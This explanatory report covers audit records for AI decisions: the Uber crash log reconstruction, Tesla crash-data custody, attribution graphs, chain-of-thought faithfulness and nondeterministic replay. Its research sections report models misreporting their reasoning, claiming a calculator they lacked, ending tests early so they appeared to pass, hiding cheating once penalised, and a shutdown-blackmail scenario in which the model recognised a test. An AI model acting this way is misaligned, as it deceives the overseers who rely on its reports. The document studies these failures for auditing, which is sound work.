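DEMM gives full credit because it counts the authorisation envelope as a substitute for the model's reasoning, while the later paper gives no credit. A list of the missing properties would be more useful to an auditor than either percentage.

The later paper also compares six formats for recording what agents do. The action was recoverable in all six, but none recorded enough to recover the model's reasoning. The policy was recoverable from the examples for Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith and OpenAI, but not from those for Anthropic, the Model Context Protocol, or OpenTelemetry with Google's Vertex. Solozobov used only one handmade example of each format, so this doesn't establish that the second group is worse. The policy was recoverable from the Bedrock example only because one step happened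 to name "refund-policy-v3".

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scores public agent traces and examples supplied with the software, which is a little closer to ordinary use. Four inputs scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1 on a related twelve-field scale. None of the scored traces had everything needed to replay a decision under a changed policy.

Brown also examined five decisions by a working program that checks proposed code edits. The program had enforced a limit that was in its local settings but missing from Quipu's recorded policies. This is a real example of the gap in the refund case, although five decisions are too few to show how common it is.

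### What a field study would have to measure

A field study would first have to measure how often real records are insufficient, because a check's overclaim rate can't exceed that share. DEMM-Bench calculates the overclaim rate by dividing the number of wrongly accepted records by the total number of cases. By design, 87.5% of the benchmark's records are insufficient. If only 10% of a company's records were insufficient, even a check that accepted every record would have an overclaim rate of 10%.

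The records would need to come from organisations' everyday operations, with their consent. Solozobov plans to collect 20 to 50 real traces for each format and have two people label them. How often the two disagree would be informative, especially on partial evidence and conflicting identities, which Solozobov expects to be the hardest to label. Solozobov accepts that the central argument should be weakened if simple checks rarely overclaim on real traces.

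The study would also have to observe auditors. Researchers could take real records, remove evidence from some, and ask auditors a specific question about each decision. They could measure how often auditors accept an insufficient record or reject a sufficient one, and how long each review takes. Wrongful rejections matter because staff can end up looking for evidence they don't need. DEMM-Bench reveals little about wrongful rejections because only its eight complete records are sufficient.

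Auditors would also need a verdict like ProofWeave's "indeterminate" for cases that the evidence doesn't settle. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats the question of whether an action complied with a stated policy as undecidable if a required field is missing.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends this approach from single actions to general claims, such as a company's statement that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The claim must first specify the policy version, the period, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's invented example, an auditor compares the agent's log with approvals stored on an authorisation server and deliveries recorded by a mail gateway.

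One delivered email without an approval contradicts the claim, provided the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved it. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every email and that each email had an approval. For another email, the company lost the relevant hour of the server's log when it moved its storage. Zhao classifies that email as undecidable because an approval may have existed.

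A field study should therefore separate the violations that auditors find from those they wrongly infer from missing records. It should also count how often auditors recognise that a case is undecidable. To score these answers, the researchers would need to know what happened from a source outside the records under test. They could plant violations themselves or use another system's log, such as the mail gateway's.

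## Reconstructing the 2018 Uber test-car crash from its logs

A field study of audit records would need evidence from outside those records, which crash investigators routinely use. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV controlled by experimental Uber software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the software's final decisions from its recorded data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline and the design rules behind it, so readers can see which parts of the explanation came from the log.

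### The last 5.6 seconds

The software tracked objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted its path, and planned the car's movements to avoid it. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | System or operator action |
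|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
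| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software first detected the woman from about 350 feet away but never labelled her a pedestrian. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

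The label changes mattered because the software normally predicted an object's path from its label, which suggested a typical goal, and its earlier positions. When the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated the object as new. By 3.9 seconds before impact, for example, the label had been "vehicle" for 0.3 seconds, and the software predicted that the vehicle would travel along the left lane. When the label switched to "other", a category with no goals, the software treated the object as stationary. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers only about 0.4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the software rarely had enough history to detect that the woman was crossing.

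At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her, and preventing a collision required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber's design then suppressed braking for one second to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The operator got no alert when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and plan a gradual slowdown, without braking hard to lessen the impact.

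The logged speeds make it possible to check roughly whether the emergency rule applied. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, and it covered about 22.3 metres before the impact. The steady deceleration needed to stop in that distance is:

a = v² ÷ 2d = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so a car starting from no braking would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road, so the lower limit came from Uber's design.

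### The why-graph and its sources

The why-graph runs backward from the alert and planned slowdown. One path leads to the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable. Another passes through the rule that delayed braking to the emergency that the software had detected a second earlier. The software detected the emergency because its steering plan had failed and it predicted that a bicycle would be in the car's lane. It based that prediction on the object's current position, the rule that discarded the object's tracking history, and the object's label, which came from the sensor readings.

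The NTSB couldn't have drawn all of this from the log.

| Link | What the log supplied | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings to label | The sensor, the label and the time | A general description of how the software combined sensors |
| Label to predicted path | Both values, and whether tracking history was available | The rules on goals and discarded history |
| Predicted path to emergency | The time and the failed steering plan | The braking limits that defined an emergency |
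| Emergency to delayed braking | The start and end of the delay | The rule, and Uber's reason for it |
| End of delay to alert | The alert and the planned slowdown | The rule against braking only to lessen an impact |

An investigator would have had trouble inferring the rules from the log alone. The label changed to "bicycle" at both 2.6 and 1.2 seconds, and tracking history was unavailable both times. Yet the software predicted a stationary object the first time and an object travelling in the car's lane the second. The NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many factors beyond those in its timeline, so even the published rules don't fully explain the difference.

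The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph as it approached the woman because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software had generated a plan to slow down for that turn. Without a record of that plan, a reader could also add a false edge from the detection to the slowdown because of their timing.

One link remains uncertain even with the design rules. Because of a slight communication delay, the data don't show whether the slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds started before the operator took the wheel.

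NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, identifies the software as version 2018.071.3p1. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay, so the later design would not explain the crash.

### Why the label changed

The log recorded when the label changed, but not why the classifier changed it. According to the NTSB, the software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras, and gave priority to certain tracking methods and to recent observations. This describes how the classifier worked in general, but doesn't identify what produced "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds and "other" at 1.5 seconds. The wheels may have become clearer as the car approached, or a different sensor reading may have taken priority, and the timeline is consistent with both explanations.

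The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, which makes an obvious malfunction less likely but doesn't help explain the labels.

The NTSB's explanation for the misclassification is not entirely convincing. Its final report says the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design didn't consider jaywalking. But it also says the software could identify pedestrians and, if it labelled them consistently, could sometimes predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk. The lack of a jaywalking goal helps to explain the wrong path, but not why the software labelled a person as a vehicle.

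To find out why the classifier failed, investigators would have needed to test it on the recorded sensor data and perhaps look inside the model. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it, preventing the crash. However, the new version included all the rule changes and other changes too, so the result doesn't show which change mattered or why the old classifier failed.

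### Checking the log against other records

Uber, the company under investigation, was the source of the main record. It supplied the dataset and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor data. The speeds in the timeline have a second source, because investigators compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from Volvo's factory-fitted modules and found the two consistent. But Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had labelled the woman, so the labels and predicted paths depend on Uber's data alone.

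Other records contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her report problems. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down from about 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before.

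Genuine video from the forward-facing cameras could also mislead people about whether a driver could have avoided the woman, because she becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was considerably better than in the footage. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

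The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety practices contributed. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17, assuming the sensors worked perfectly.

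In late 2017 Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely used its recordings to check whether operators were paying attention. A why-graph built only from the last few seconds of the car's log would leave out these decisions. In interviews, other Uber operators said they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which helped establish that the danger was foreseeable.

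### Custody of the crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

The Tempe reconstruction depended on Uber handing over its data. US law bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so people who sue a company may need to obtain the underlying data themselves, which took years in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He looked away to find a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

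The dispute over evidence centred on a "collision snapshot", the closest equivalent to the log in the Uber case. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car's computer compiles this package of data, and Tesla can turn it into a video of what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding.

According to Electrek (2025), whose coverage is strongly critical of Tesla, the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy as well. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers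 all along. Thadani and Siddiqui report both statements but don't reconcile them.

About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician there gave him a drive and told him the data on it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that switching on the computer could start software updates and put the snapshot at risk.

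The police kept the hardware, and in 2024 the plaintiffs obtained it. Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was helping the plaintiffs, objected because powering it on could destroy evidence. Both sides agreed on terms for access, and that October the hacker searched a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes, greentheonly found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

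Anchoring a hash of the snapshot on the night of the crash could have let the plaintiffs check a recovered copy, but it could not have restored a deleted one. They recovered the snapshot because the police had kept a computer that still contained it. greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that the same recovery would no longer be possible.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The plaintiffs' lawyers said it was intentional. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

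The recovered data did not settle who was responsible. In a video that greentheonly made from the data, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path through the parked SUV. Smith argued that the video showed McGee had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed Autopilot had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both sides accepted the detections as evidence but disagreed about what Tesla and the driver should have done.

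In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% to blame, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports. Tesla had to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Later that month, Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because the jury had heard evidence about the missing data. Poor handling of the data after the crash could make the crash harder to investigate but could not have caused it, and Tesla's motion says the court had already concluded that this handling lacked the necessary connection to the plaintiffs' injuries.

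Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In September the plaintiffs urged that court to leave the verdict in place (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that Tesla was asking the court to throw the verdict out, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash.

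Investigators of AI agents can face similar gaps. After an AI-driven intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from partial logs. That count doesn't show how many actions were missing.

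## When a model's explanation differs from its computation

Investigators couldn't prompt the classifier in Uber's test car to explain why it labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle. An operator can prompt a language model to explain its output, and could store the explanation beside that output in a why-graph. But the explanation may describe a calculation that the model never performed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a clear case of a model's explanation differing from its computation. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the team's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it had used a different one.

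The model had worked along parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get "near 92". Another handled only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The team found the same components active in the conversation as in the bare sum, so the model hadn't switched to the school method when a person asked.

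Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through adjustments that improved its answers. A reviewer who checked the stored explanation would find no errors, because 6 + 9 is 15 and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, even though the explanation is a false description of what the model did.

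### How to make an attribution graph

The evidence for the two paths comes from an attribution graph, which traces how parts of a model contribute to one piece of its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through layers. Attention components move information between positions in the text, and components called MLPs process it at each position. MLPs are made of artificial neurons. Most of these neurons have several unrelated functions, so a list of active neurons explains very little.

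The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs' outputs using a small number of "features" at a time. Features are units that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active at each token. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model".

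The best replacement built to imitate a smaller test model predicted the same next token as that model on only 50% of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms that correct for the differences between the two models and keep the attention patterns from the original model's run. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

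The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge has a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, the feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 from the "6 + 9" feature, 0.4 from a feature for arithmetic in general, and 0.6 from an error term. The "6 + 9" feature supplies 75% of the total, and the 15% from the error term is unexplained.

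Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes those with little effect on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then read examples of text in which each remaining feature is active, label the feature, and group similar features by hand. They made many labelling mistakes even with addition. For example, they at first thought the "6 + 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5.

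The last step is to test the graph on the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9 while keeping the same estimate of size. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph had identified features that affected the answer, but it didn't fully predict their effects.

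A test outside arithmetic gives stronger support. The "6 + 9" feature is also active when Haiku completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps calculate the publication year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the "9 + 9" feature, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

### Two kinds of edge

An attribution graph looks like a why-graph, but its edges make a different sort of claim.

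| | Why-graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Rules, evidence, model outputs, approvals, actions and results | Features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs |
| Meaning of an edge | One item led to another or went into it | One feature raised or lowered another in an approximation of the model |
| Source of an edge | Software records it at the time, or someone infers it later | Researchers calculate it from the model and the input |
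| Typical error | A missing or false entry | The approximation reaches the right output by the wrong route |
| How to check it | Compare it with other records | Change the feature in the original model |

PROV does not specify how to establish that an input influenced a result. An attribution graph is one attempt to establish this. An operator who attaches such a graph to the model's node should mark all its edges as inferred and store the transcoder's version and the test results with them.

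Researchers can calculate the graph months after the decision if someone has kept the exact input, the output and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. This is a good reason for an evidence ledger to identify the exact model version.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including the addition problem, come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's computation.

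Error terms sometimes hide almost all of the computation that researchers want to trace. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled letters to ask Haiku for malware, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

The method also doesn't explain attention. In one example, Haiku correctly chooses B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Many decisions an auditor would want to examine are also choices from a short list, such as approve, refuse or refer to a person.

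Even when a graph is readable, the real model may work differently from what it shows. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the original model and its approximation and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week research project, used a toy model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder replaced a calculation with several steps with a sum of single-step ones, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the steps it actually took. The pressure to use few features, which makes the graphs readable, can encourage this substitution.

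The work is also slow. A trained person can usually understand a graph within one or two hours, and testing it takes longer. Each graph explains only one token, so a one-page refusal letter could require hundreds of graphs unless the reviewer could pick out a few decisive words.

Most companies that use AI couldn't make these graphs, because the method needs access to the model's weights. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* also needs transcoders that someone has already trained for the model. A lender that sends its cases to a commercial model over the internet has neither.

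According to Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, teams from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model that handles images and text, but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. The method is therefore more suitable for investigating a few important outputs than for explaining every decision in a ledger.

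### When written reasoning matches the computation

Haiku described how it had done the addition after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input as it continues writing.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three examples of such reasoning. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the second, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

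In the third example, the person asking added that they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backward by dividing 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning consistently led to those instead. In the square-root problem, Haiku reached the right answer whatever they suggested.

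In a log, all three examples could look like ordinary working. The graphs distinguished them but didn't show why Haiku had used the person's answer, because that depended on attention.

### Testing models with planted hints

Attribution graphs cover a handful of cases, so most estimates of faithfulness come from simpler experiments. The best known, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

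*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results from Chen and colleagues. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints, the models learned to exploit them but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

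Young repeated the main test on 12 open-weight models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the type of hint. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

| Content of the hint | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
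|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Young's sixth hint rearranged the options and changed too few answers for a useful comparison. Hints that applied social pressure had the lowest rates. A loan file could contain something similar, such as a manager's note that the applicant seems unreliable. The model might follow the note and then write an explanation that mentions only income and repayments.

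Operators also need to consider which text they store, because a ledger that kept only the final answers would lose most mentions of the hint. In a rougher keyword check, Young found such mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful, the search combined with a panel of three language models rated 82.6% faithful, and a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated 69.7% faithful. For the professor hint, the combined method gave 97.3% and the stricter judge 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge often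 found that their reasoning didn't rely on the professor's opinion. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first under one method and seventh under another.

It is hard to tell whether models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the original experiment and 74.8% in Young's. But Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed.

According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence a model's written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Failure to mention a hint therefore shows that an explanation is incomplete, but not that the model invented the rest.

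Researchers can test faithfulness without hints by altering the written steps and checking whether the answer changes, or by removing the knowledge behind a step from the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that the two kinds of faithfulness these tests measure are related but asymmetric, so auditors still have no single score to look up.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no planted hints. One warning sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and argued for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

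### Whether to store the reasoning

The Agent Flight Recorder leaves out a model's reasoning, while the draft internet standard for agent records includes it. The research partly supports both approaches.

A model's reasoning can expose misconduct that its actions alone would hide. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment with an AI that cheated by ending software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the AI's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. An auditor looking for the same trick would have a similar advantage if the ledger recorded the model's reasoning.

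There are also reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to reflect its computation to some extent. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, though models can continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models could do little to reshape their reasoning when researchers told them to.

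A model's stated reasoning can omit important causes of its decision. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates its internal activity into English. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had a chance to blackmail him. It refused on ethical grounds. Its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the tool's translations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". If recognizing a test contributed to the refusal, an auditor who read only the reasoning would be too confident that the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

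Reading a model's reasoning can make a reviewer worse at catching violations. In a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Exame, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by a related model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the miss rate rose. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots, so a different reviewer might have done better.

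A model's reasoning can mislead a reviewer by giving a respectable reason for doing the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stay faithful to a source. Of Claude's reasoning texts, 65.1% contained an argument that the source was misinformation and were followed by an unfaithful output. Such reasoning looks responsible to a reader who doesn't have the original instruction, so a ledger that stores reasoning should also store the instruction.

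Using the stored text in training can also destroy its value. In another OpenAI experiment that Naru News describes, researchers penalised a model for reasoning that mentioned cheating. The model still cheated, though less often, and stopped mentioning it. A company that trained its agents to produce clean-looking records could get the same result.

Operators can often store only what the provider gives them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked providers' documentation in May, OpenAI returns summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic can return the reasoning or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models leave it out by default. A summary is itself model output and may omit the sentence an auditor needs.

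On balance, the reasoning is worth keeping where privacy rules and contracts allow, because nobody can recover discarded reasoning after an incident. The institute's result suggests that reviewers should probably judge the actions before reading the reasoning.

### Testing a stated reason

An operator can test a stated reason without looking inside the model. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which the operator changes the factors in the prompt that are decisive according to the model's reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies.

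In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated a similar process. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When an investigating agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error.

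Each investigation involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2, which is affordable for a disputed decision. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results as facts and the explanation the agent draws from them as an interpretation that may be partly wrong. A why-graph could keep this distinction by recording each rerun as an event and the explanation as an inferred edge.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to predict which edits will change its behaviour. An AI predictor did no better with any of three tools than with the transcript alone. One was the kind of tool that Anthropic had used on Opus 4.6. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. So a description of what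 is active inside a model is weak evidence of why it acted. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, and they excluded methods that change a model's internal activity.

### What the record can claim

The wording of a record should match the evidence behind it. Suppose a letting agency uses a language model to assess applications, and the model recommends refusing one and gives irregular income as the reason. The figures below are invented.

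| Evidence in the ledger | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The model's explanation | The model gave irregular income as its reason |
| A provider's summary of the reasoning | The summary mentions irregular income |
| Thirty reruns of the original and thirty with a regular income | Changing the income reduced refusals from 27 of 30 to 4 of 30 |
| An attribution graph and tests on the original model | Features related to income contributed to the word "refuse", and suppressing them made it less likely |

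Even the last two rows don't establish that irregular income was the only reason. The applicant's address might also have mattered, and neither the reruns nor the graph would necessarily show it.

The why-graph should record the explanation as a model output, with an edge back to the run that produced it. If the model wrote its reasoning before the recommendation, the graph can also record that this text was available when the model produced the recommendation. As with any other input, this doesn't establish that the text affected the recommendation. For the sum, an accurate record would include "carried the 1" as part of the method Claude 3.5 Haiku described, but not as a step it performed.

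## Running a recorded decision again

The letting agency in the last example counted refusals out of thirty because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. This variation complicates replay, which is running a recorded decision again from its stored inputs to see whether the result is the same. If the result differs, a reviewer can't immediately tell whether somebody changed the record or the model gave a different answer to the same inputs.

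Some of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the answer never changes.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test of whether a model repeats its answer when given the same prompt. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced some of the software that does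 the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Why the answers differed

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 → 1,230 + 4 → 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) → 1,230 + 8 → 1,240

In the first line, each 4 disappears in the rounding. In the second, the two 4s add up to enough to survive it.

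When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), every result was identical to the last bit. The lab found that changing answers weren't caused by a GPU's many parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

The order changed because the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together, changed. With a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum alone. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the parts. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

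The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with SGLang, a program for running language models. Changing only the load on the server changed the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses.

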